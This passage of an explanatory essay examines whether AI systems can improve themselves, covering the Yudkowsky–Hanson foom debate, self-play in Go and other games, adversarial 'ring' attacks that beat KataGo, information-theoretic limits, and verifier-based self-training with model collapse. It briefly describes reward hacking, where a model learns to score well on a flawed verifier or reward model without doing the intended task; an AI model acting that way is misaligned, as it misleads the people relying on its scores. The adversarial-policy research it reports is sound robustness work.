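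1. Start with a weak policy, A, that makes quick decisions.
2. Call A many times and combine the results into a better decision than A would make alone. This is the amplification.
3. Train A to give the better decision directly, then repeat.

AlphaGo Zero amplifies its neural network with tree search. A system that answers questions could amplify itself by splitting a question into parts. To decide whether a city should build a bridge, it might separately work out how many people would use the bridge, what it would cost and whether a ferry would be enough, then combine the answers. Training would then teach the system to reach the same conclusion in one step. The method doesn't depend on self-play, and MuZero used it for single-player Atari games.

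Christiano was interested in this because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and it isn't clear where to get one that captures what people care about. Amplification needs a way to make a policy smarter without changing what it is trying to do, and he thought letting a well-intentioned system "think longer" might work.

He says that if powerful AI is built like AlphaGo Zero, "by good fortune", this might take us much of the way to an aligned AI. He does not claim that it will be built that way, or that AlphaGo Zero makes foom more likely. He also says that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned. In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky objected to a further assumption, that a system made of aligned parts must itself be aligned, because the parts may carry out a computation without understanding what it is for.

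Go also differs from most other uses of the method, such as a discussion about a bridge, because every game ends with a winner. Charlie Steiner pointed out in the comments that this is true even when both players move at random, and that it keeps the program's predictions from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

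A later post, *fig's shortform*, corrects Christiano's mention of rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero doesn't use. It adds that AlphaGo Fan used tree search only when playing, whereas AlphaGo Zero also used it during learning. Christiano's description therefore fits AlphaGo Zero but not AlphaGo Fan, although both combined neural networks with search.

### What language models changed

In 2017, no AI system was broad enough for the test Hanson had proposed, but language models later came much closer. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reread Yudkowsky's post after the release of GPT-3 and thought much of it applied again. OpenAI had taken a simple standard design, the transformer, and added a great deal of computing power. The resulting model beat many specialised programs without extra training for their tasks, and making it bigger improved it further. Kokotajlo was less sure that OpenAI had pulled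 far ahead of others. A year later, he put GPT-3's lead at one or two years.

This counts against Hanson, who had expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of tools, but it came largely from one general design. His estimate of centuries also now looks far too long. He can claim some credit for his "thousands of small insights", since *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. But those were improvements to one general system, not the separate tools for each job that Hanson had expected.

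Language models also count against the lesson that Yudkowsky drew from AlphaGo Zero, because they did not discard human knowledge. Their developers trained them on a large share of everything people have written and chose the mixture very carefully. The same essay points out that Google's PaLM 2 paper lists 18 authors for the section on data, more than for the one on architecture. Even among game-playing programs, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, started by learning from human games.

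A comment from the 2017 discussion helps explain how both men could be partly wrong. The commenter argued that program length is a poor measure of a system's complexity if the system takes in more complexity from its training data, and that self-play data are the simplest and easiest to obtain. AlphaGo Zero's program is short, and its data are simple because they are generated from the rules of Go. A language model also has a fairly short program, but its data record what billions of people have observed, worked out and argued about. Hanson underestimated what a simple program could do with such data, and Yudkowsky, in his argument from Go, underestimated how much the data would matter.

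Part of the barrier Yudkowsky described has therefore fallen. An AI can absorb much of what humans have recorded, far faster than any person can. But we can't infer from this how quickly it can learn things that nobody has recorded.

### Who predicted better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* goes through the debate and compares the predictions that events have tested:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who the essay thinks did better |
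|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, but only a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
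| Can the right architecture make up for a lack of human content? | Largely | No | Unclear |

Overall, the essay gives Hanson a slight lead. It leaves the last question open because the answer depends on whether language models or AlphaGo Zero is the better guide to future AI. One commenter sided with Hanson on that question, calling game-playing AI "an exception rather than the rule". The same commenter thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on short timelines and general architectures, and Hanson on computing power and the need for massive investment.

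Some of the other verdicts are open to dispute. Commenters objected that developers still train most new language models from scratch, which would be surprising if systems could easily share knowledge. Others replied that models can learn from each other's outputs, and that averaging the weights of two models can work if both started from the same partly trained network.

The question about computing power matters most for foom. If progress depends mainly on better algorithms, an AI could improve itself overnight on the hardware it already has. If it depends on more computing power, someone has to make or buy the chips first. In the debate, Yudkowsky thought a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996. The essay estimates that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became about 44 times more efficient by one measure, while the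 computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. The 4 TPUs in the first line of Yudkowsky's post are what AlphaGo Zero needed to play, not to train. AlphaZero's training run for chess used 5,000 TPUs.

Yudkowsky has since revised part of his view. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that AlphaZero and deep learning had shifted his thinking a lot. He said he had concentrated on self-improvement as his strongest reply to Hanson, and had missed the more boring possibility that AI would become powerful through rapid scaling. People in 2008, he said, did not expect to make progress by using 10,000 TPUs on a problem.

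Yudkowsky thinks this mistake put him too close to Hanson's view, and says that reality turned out more extreme than his own position. As evidence, he recalls arguing with Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so a general architecture should be able to handle many domains. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the published debate did not find this argument, though Yudkowsky did say there that human-level AI would work across domains.

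Ngo concluded that if people in 2008 had known a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected self-improvement to get AI to human-level generality. He had expected it to become the main driver of progress once AI was already far advanced, and he still does. AlphaGo Zero provides no direct evidence on that claim, because it improved at Go without changing the learning algorithm or network design that DeepMind's researchers had written.

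## Why does self-play work so well in Go?

Go suits self-play unusually well. It has two players, one wins what the other loses, and both can see the whole board. The rules are exact, every game has a definite result, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A program can also copy itself to get an opponent of the right strength. In games that lack one or more of these properties, self-play has often needed changes or human data to work.

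### What a simulated board provides

With exact rules, a computer can start a game from any position. AlphaZero began every game on an empty board, even though games of Go often last more than 250 moves. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes a variant, Go-Exploit, that starts many of its games from positions it reached earlier. Go-Exploit needed less experience than AlphaZero and became stronger in Connect Four and on a 9 × 9 Go board. A physical robot can't return to the exact state it was in before it fell. Engineers can build a simulator of the robot, but a policy trained in it will also learn from the simulator's errors.

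A game of Go ends in a definite result, which corrects the program's predictions. Where there is no such result, somebody has to supply a judge, and training then rewards whatever the judge approves, including what it approves by mistake.

Self-play also needs many games, so each one has to take little time and compute. AlphaZero's self-play in Go took roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours. In StarCraft II, a video game about building bases and armies, each of DeepMind's agents played up to 200 years' worth of normal-speed games in 14 days, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020).

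Self-play gives a program an equal opponent, which makes each result informative. A result carries one bit of information if both sides have a 50% chance of winning, but only about 0.08 bits on average if one side wins 99% of the time. The opponent also improves as the program does, which creates what *Learning to Play* calls a natural curriculum, with examples that run from easy to hard. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had to build such a curriculum by hand in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, when they trained a new network against the Go program KataGo. A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, so they started it against early versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as it began to win.

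### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Let u(σ, τ) be a player's average payoff from using strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ. A strategy may include choosing between moves at random. An equilibrium strategy σ* is one with the best possible worst case:

σ* = argmax over σ of [min over τ of u(σ, τ)].

In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v, such that one player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v and the other can hold that player to v. If each player is equally likely to get either side, v must be 0, because otherwise both players could guarantee themselves a positive payoff and the payoffs could not add up to zero. The equilibrium strategy σ* therefore has an average payoff u(σ*, τ) ≥ 0 against every opponent strategy τ, so it never loses on average.

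This is why a program that has never played a human can safely do so. An opponent's mistake can only help it. In an example from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, a program picks the move that earns at least 3 points against the best reply. The human replies badly, and the program gets 7.

The guarantee applies only to a program that has reached equilibrium, and it doesn't cover winning by as much as possible against a weak player. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. But this applies to "principled" self-play algorithms, and simply training a program against its latest copy may not be one.

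### How self-play can go in circles

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it averages (0 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0, and it also averages 0 against paper, scissors or any mixture of the three.

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version only to beat the previous one. If the first version always plays rock, the second will always play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats its predecessor, but after three rounds of training the program is back where it started. Anyone who knows which version is playing can beat it every time.

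One remedy is fictitious play, in which each new version learns to beat the average of all earlier ones. If the first two versions play rock and paper, this average is half rock and half paper. Paper scores 0.5 per game against it, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third version plays paper again. The average is now one third rock and two thirds paper, and scissors does as well as paper. Scissors soon enters the mixture, and in the long run each move's share approaches a third. The average over all versions reaches the equilibrium, although each version still plays a single move.

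AlphaGo Zero always played against its best current network, which could have led it to cycle through strategies without improving. Full information reduces this risk, because a game in which players take turns and nothing is hidden always has an optimal strategy that doesn't need randomness. Strength in Go is also mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as players get better, but Wang and colleagues' own results with KataGo are evidence against it.

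### Hidden information in poker, Stratego and StarCraft II

A poker player who bets only with strong hands reveals their strength by betting, so good play has to include some unpredictable bluffs. AlphaGo Zero's tree search isn't designed to play unpredictably. Bakhtin and colleagues call it unsound for games with hidden information, including games with simultaneous moves.

Other self-play algorithms can handle hidden information. Counterfactual regret minimization tracks how much better each alternative action would have done and makes the better ones more likely. A program that used it beat professionals at two-player poker. Pluribus later did the same at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. With six players, the zero-sum guarantee no longer applies, but poker gives players little reason to cooperate. Another method, DeepNash, approximates an equilibrium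 in Stratego, a board game where players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's.

StarCraft II also hides most of what the opponent is doing, and its players control hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar began by imitating games between human experts. It then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of agents, which *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes as a way to deal with cycles between strategies:

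- Main agents trained against themselves and everyone else in the league.
- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. The researchers periodically reset them to the agent that had learned from human games, which kept their strategies varied.

AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Reinforcement learning from scratch also produced a strong player, according to *AI and Wargaming*, but AlphaStar reached the top rank, Grandmaster, only when it started from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues list Dota 2, which also has hidden information and real-time play, among the successes of self-play without human data, so AlphaStar's result doesn't show that human data are necessary in every complex video game.

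### Diplomacy: when players need each other

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one player can win, so the game is zero-sum, but it is hard to do well without help from others. In the version that Bakhtin and colleagues studied, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's attack.

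With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects its user. Two players can work together against the third, and a group may settle on one of many conventions for cooperating. DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game with anyone other than copies of itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new program, Diplodocus, that also played against itself but had to stay close to human play. They first trained a network to imitate people, which gives each action a probability τ(a). They then subtracted a penalty from the program's expected score, equal to a constant λ times a measure of how far its policy had moved from τ. After enough rounds of search, this makes the probability of an action proportional to

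τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose one order 60% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rare one has an expected score 0.01 higher. With λ = 0.1, the program still chooses the common order about 54 times as often. With λ = 0.0001, it almost always chooses the rare one. When Diplodocus searched for a move, it assumed that players had values of λ across this whole range, but for its own moves it almost always used 0.0001. It could therefore plan around roughly human behaviour while playing to win.

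The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. A player's score depended on the supply centres they held at the end, and seven equal players would average 14.3%.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play close to human play | 27% | 1 |
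| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat a model of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

DORA was therefore about average in a field that ranged from beginners to experts. The margins of error were too wide to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, but the difference between Diplodocus and DORA was large.

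Starting from human games was not enough to close this gap. In a separate test against other programs, a version of DORA that began by imitating people scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA itself and 28–29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Without the penalty, self-play gradually moved away from human conventions, so the human data had to keep influencing the program throughout training.

### Overcooked: when both players want the same thing

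Carroll and colleagues studied a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward, so one player's mistake hurts both. Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which a program chooses a move that would earn 8 points if its partner made the best reply, but the partner chooses differently and they get only 1.

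The researchers trained one set of agents through self-play. For another agent, they trained a network to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchen layouts and setting aside half the data for testing. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner. The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse with a simulated human.

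The researchers also recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three layouts and about as well as the best self-play agent in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people adapted to the self-play agents' habits.

Some of these habits were arbitrary. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved around the ring in a fixed direction for each part of the task, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Two copies of the same agent never have this problem, so self-play doesn't correct it.

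Human data may not be the only solution. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with a deliberately varied set of conventions scored higher with human partners in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did. But variety helps only if it includes what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a pool of artificial players kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worth nothing.

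### The gaps in KataGo

Go has all the properties that favour self-play, but self-play has left serious weaknesses in Go programs. Wang and colleagues found such weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. KataGo's network stayed fixed during this training. The adversary had no access to the network's weights, but its search could use the network to predict KataGo's replies.

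Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations per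 move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, much as in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

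The zero-sum guarantee doesn't rule this out. Proofs that self-play reaches an equilibrium typically assume that the program visits every position repeatedly, and Go has about 10¹⁷² positions. At 250 moves each, the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run would contain only about 7 billion. Two good players rarely build large rings of this kind, so self-play provides little practice with them.

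### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs. They took a later version of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. They also put another version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to defend against them. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the type of network. For each one, they then trained new adversaries:

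| Repair | Wins by a new ring attack at 65,536 simulations per move | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% | A different kind of attack won 91% of games against a slightly older version at 512 simulations |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | A cheaper attack won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | 78% | The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% at 512 simulations |

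The repairs made attacks harder. A new ring attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI. However, KataGo mostly learned to stop the attacks it had trained on, while a person who understands one ring attack can easily handle the others.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause. When a program only plays opponents with its own strengths and blind spots, little pushes it to explore further. The researchers can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks, and nobody has shown that a different training method would remove the weakness. They suggest trying DeepNash's method, or methods that train a varied population of players, as AlphaStar did.

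### How much the gaps matter

KataGo is still far stronger than any human in ordinary games. People had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The adversary could also practise against an opponent that never changed, which it couldn't do with a human champion. The attacks don't change the conclusion that self-play can produce superhuman average results without human games.

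They matter more if someone will deliberately look for mistakes, or if one rare mistake would do serious harm. They also show that a program can't find all its own gaps by playing itself, even in a game with a perfect simulator. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews a member of an online computer Go community who says people there look for positions KataGo misreads so it can train on them. KataGo's developers have also added positions from the adversaries' games. The rules of Go were enough to score all these positions, but self-play had not produced enough of them, so people had to supply them.

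## Where can new knowledge come from in a closed system?

The rules of Go determine which side can win from any position, including the ring positions that KataGo misjudged. A program that trains only by playing itself therefore can't learn anything about Go that the rules don't imply. AlphaZero trained this way and went from playing chess at random to beating Stockfish, even though two theorems seem to show that such a program gains almost no information.

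### The objection from information theory

The data processing inequality limits what computation can add to data. Let W be something unknown, X some data about it, and Y the result of any computation that uses only X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Software can sharpen a blurred photo of a number plate, for example, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the photo, so any clear digit it puts there is a guess.

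A similar limit holds for Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a million zeros have a low K, and a million coin flips almost certainly have a high one. Running a program f on x adds little more than the complexity of f itself:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) uses AlphaZero to show how strange these limits look in practice. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also a short program. Training uses random numbers, but a computer can generate them from a short seed, which makes the run deterministic. The finished network has tens of millions of parameters, but anyone with the rules, the program and the seed could in principle repeat the run and get the same network. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore hardly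 greater than that of those three inputs.

Perfect play is even simpler, because a short program can find the best move by following every continuation to the end of the game. But running it would take far more time than anyone has. With unlimited computing power, nobody would need AlphaZero's network. Finzi and colleagues accept both theorems but say the problem is that neither accounts for the amount of computation required.

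### What a limited observer can learn

An example from Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, shows why search time matters. One of 1,024 closed boxes contains a coin, so learning which box it is in provides 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone with time to open 512 boxes finds the coin half the time and learns all 10 bits. Otherwise they rule out half the boxes and learn 1 bit, which makes the average 5.5 bits. With more time they would learn more on average, even though the contents of the boxes stay the same.

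Finzi and colleagues build a time limit into the definition of information itself. Given some data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that can predict the data within that time and makes the following sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

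A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program can only give each side a probability of one half. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long sequence that has almost the same values as coin flips on both measures, even though anyone with the seed could predict every bit. So computation can increase information in this sense, but here it only adds apparent randomness.

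Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test when computation produces structure. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the row almost perfectly and had little left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the outcome were random. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and take the same time to run, so using computing power doesn't by itself produce much for a model to learn.

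Another experiment with rule 54 suggests why a learner might need more knowledge than the rule contains. A model without enough computing power to simulate 64 steps has to find shortcuts, such as how certain moving patterns travel and what happens when they collide. As the models got more computing power, their estimated epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain point, models that wrote out intermediate rows did better, probably because they could now apply the rule repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity then dropped abruptly.

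On this account, AlphaZero's network is a large collection of shortcuts for a calculation that is easy to describe but too long to carry out. This seems to answer the objection convincingly, though Finzi and colleagues never measured AlphaZero's epiplexity. They proved that data with increasing epiplexity exist, but the proof depends on a standard assumption from cryptography and guarantees only very slow, logarithmic growth. The evidence for large amounts of epiplexity comes from estimates on trained networks, and one of their two estimation methods typically gives values several times higher than the other.

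High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that what a model has learned will help with a particular new task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on human chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The position-first format is harder, because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and it gave higher epiplexity. After some further training, the position-first models were much better than the moves-first models at judging which side had the advantage, but about equally good at chess puzzles. A network could likewise learn a great deal from self-play in Go and gain nothing that helps with medicine.

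### Consequences and facts

The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, so enough computation will settle the question. But a program could play chess forever without learning who won the 1972 world championship, because the rules contain no information about the winner and, by the data processing inequality, nothing computed from them can either. The inequality doesn't prevent a program from finding the best moves, because the rules already determine them.

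Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction. A learner can reach consequences that were already implicit in its data by searching longer or representing the data differently, just as factoring a large number reveals factors that the number already determined. Only observations, experiments or other outside input can change the evidence itself.

Many practical questions involve both calculation and measurement. An engineer can simulate how a bridge will respond to wind, using the laws of mechanics and a measured value for the strength of steel. If the steel delivered to the site is weaker than that value, the engineer can't discover this by running more simulations.

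The distinction is harder to see for language models. A model might combine two published results and draw a conclusion that no person has drawn, but the conclusion would still follow from observations that people had made. Finzi and colleagues consider whether a simulation of the basic laws of physics could in principle reproduce natural data, and conclude that the necessary computing power is probably out of reach for any physical observer. The simulation would also need the right initial state, which someone would have to measure.

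### Schaul's three conditions

Even when the answer to a question follows from the rules, a system still has to find it. In a position paper with no experiments, Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can learn any ability if it meets three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and aligned with what an outside observer wants, its experience must cover a broad enough range of situations, and it must have enough computing power and memory. Schaul suggests that the third condition, scale, may be only a temporary problem, since fairly simple reinforcement learning methods have repeatedly succeeded once researchers gave them enough experience and computing power.

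Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage. Schaul points out that even if a critic never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, the agent may never try the better one. KataGo's weakness with large rings of stones fits this description.

Schaul's main example is a theorem-proving system whose goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The system has a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of statements to prove, and an initially empty collection for lemmas, or intermediate results. The agent gets a reward of +1 for every new verified proof of a statement in the first collection. Over time, it might learn to break theorems into parts and formulate reusable lemmas, and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis.

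In this example, most of the difficulty is in coverage. The proof checker will reject every false proof, but it won't help the agent find the right lemmas. The reward, taken literally, would also let the agent collect points for many slightly different correct proofs of the same easy theorem.

Schaul considers it a fundamental challenge to keep a system's internal feedback aligned with what the observer wants as the agent changes. Reinforcement learning can correct the agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it can't fix wrong feedback. Schaul says that mathematics avoids most of this feedback problem.

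He finds none of the usual training signals for language models good enough for this purpose. Predicting the next word is well grounded in real text, but it isn't closely aligned with what people use the models for, and it can't take a model beyond its training data. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but they come from outside the system. Developers can bring them inside by training a reward model to imitate them, but the agent may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

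Schaul proposes using many "language games", each with its own rules and a score that a computer can calculate. Reliable scoring is easier to design for a narrow game than for language in general. A "meta-critic" would choose which games the agent plays, and could evaluate each game later, based on what the agent had learned from it. This makes the critic's task easier but doesn't remove it, since a meta-critic that chose the wrong games would train the wrong abilities.

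### The gap between solving and checking

Feedback helps only if it separates a system's better answers from its worse ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model f answers a set of questions with an average score of J(f). A verifier g rates the answers, and a filter keeps those with high ratings. The gap is the improvement from filtering:

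gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f).

If the model then learns to match the score of the filtered answers to within a small error ε, its own score rises by at least gap − ε. Self-improvement therefore depends on the gap, and without one, another round should bring no real improvement. The model's answers also have to vary in quality, since otherwise filtering can't separate better answers from worse ones.

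A solver that is right 1% of the time produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones in 10,000 attempts. A perfect verifier keeps only the 100 right answers, so the training set is 100% correct, 99 percentage points above the solver's own accuracy. If the verifier accepts all the right answers but also 5% of the wrong ones, it lets through 495 wrong answers, and about 83% of the training set (495 / 595) is wrong. This verifier judges about 95% of all answers correctly, but wrong answers are so common that the few it accepts outnumber the right ones.

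The training set is still much better than the solver's raw output, with 17% right instead of 1%. Further improvement depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. If the model learns to reproduce each filtered set exactly, and the verifier accepts a random 5% of wrong answers each round, the model's accuracy rises from 1% to 17%, then 80%, then 99%. But if the verifier always accepts the same kind of mistake and rejects all others, accuracy stays at 17%. After one round, every answer is either right or contains the mistake that the verifier misses, so the filter removes nothing and the gap is zero, although 83% of the answers are wrong. This is a simple case of reward hacking, scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

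Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models that generated 128 answers to each maths problem and then judged them. For the smallest models, filtering usually brought no improvement or made the results worse. It helped medium-sized and large models, at least when they reasoned about an answer before rating it. With some checking methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement also increased with the computing power used in pretraining. When one model checked another's answers, a stronger verifier increased the gap and a stronger solver reduced it.

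On information-retrieval tasks, most models couldn't improve themselves, as one would expect if the answers were facts they had never learned, because they would then have little basis for recognising the right answers either. Repeating the procedure reduced the gap to about zero within a few rounds, and the answers became less varied. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the relationship between the gap and improvement doesn't depend on the model.

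AlphaGo Zero avoided this early stop because its search improved along with its network, and the rules of Go scored every game.

### What happens without a check

A model that trains on all its own output, without any filter, has no gap to use. Zenil and colleagues show this with a short calculation. If a new model R learns from unlimited samples of an old model Q, its average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

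H(Q), the entropy of the old model's output, is fixed. D(Q‖R) measures how much the new model differs from the old one, and it reaches its minimum of zero when they are the same. At best, pure self-imitation therefore produces an exact copy of the old model, with no improvement.

A model copied from a limited number of its own samples gets worse. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. In each round, they draw N samples from it and use the observed frequencies as the next model. Diversity, measured as the probability that two random draws differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round, so with 100 samples half of it disappears in about 69 rounds. An outcome missing from one sample can never come back, and eventually only one outcome remains. The calculation isolates one cause of decline and doesn't describe neural network training in general.

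Researchers have found a similar decline, called model collapse, in actual generative models. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) discuss Shumailov and others' 2024 finding that successive generations of models deteriorated as their training data filled with earlier models' output. They also cite Dohmatob and others, who found that even a tiny share of synthetic data can start a collapse, after which adding more data no longer helps. Zhang and colleagues consider model collapse a separate obstacle that could stop even a system with a perfect understanding of itself.

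But whether a model collapses depends on how its developers use the synthetic data. According to Zenil and colleagues' summary of the later replies, collapse can occur when synthetic data replace the original data, but developers can prevent it by keeping the original data and adding the synthetic data to them. Correcting the synthetic data can also stabilise training. Song and colleagues cite work by Gillman and others in which a reliable verifier showed promise in preventing collapse.

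A model's error can keep shrinking towards zero even as the share of outside data does too. Zenil and colleagues describe a model that mixes its own distribution with a fixed outside one in every round. If the outside share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, half of the error never goes away. They therefore reject as too strong the condition that the outside share must stay above a fixed minimum. In this model, the error shrinks towards zero as long as the running total of the outside shares grows without limit.

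Their main argument is that generating data is not enough for self-improvement, because a system also needs a way to tell better from worse that doesn't come from its own output. When the same family of models writes the examples, supplies the answers and judges the results, a model's score can rise because its outputs have become more consistent with each other, even if they haven't improved.

They don't consider self-play in Go closed in this sense, because the rules stay fixed whatever the policy does. Schaul calls such a system closed, but only because nothing enters it from outside once it is running. The two papers use the word differently and don't disagree about Go.

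Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". They use the term "symbolic model synthesis" for building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them against evidence or formal rules. They also count neural networks that do this, so their conclusion excludes much less than the subtitle suggests.

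### What a verifier changes

Most of these negative results assume that nothing independent checks the model's output. The table shows which parts of each result still hold when a verifier reliably accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

| Result | Main assumption | With a reliable verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Computation can't add information about an unknown fact | The system gets no new evidence | Still true, but doesn't stop it from learning consequences of known rules |
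| Self-imitation produces a copy at best | The new model learns from all of the old model's output | Doesn't apply, because filtering changes what the model learns from |
| Repeated sampling reduces diversity | Each sample completely replaces the previous model | Wrong answers can't take over, but right answers can become less varied |
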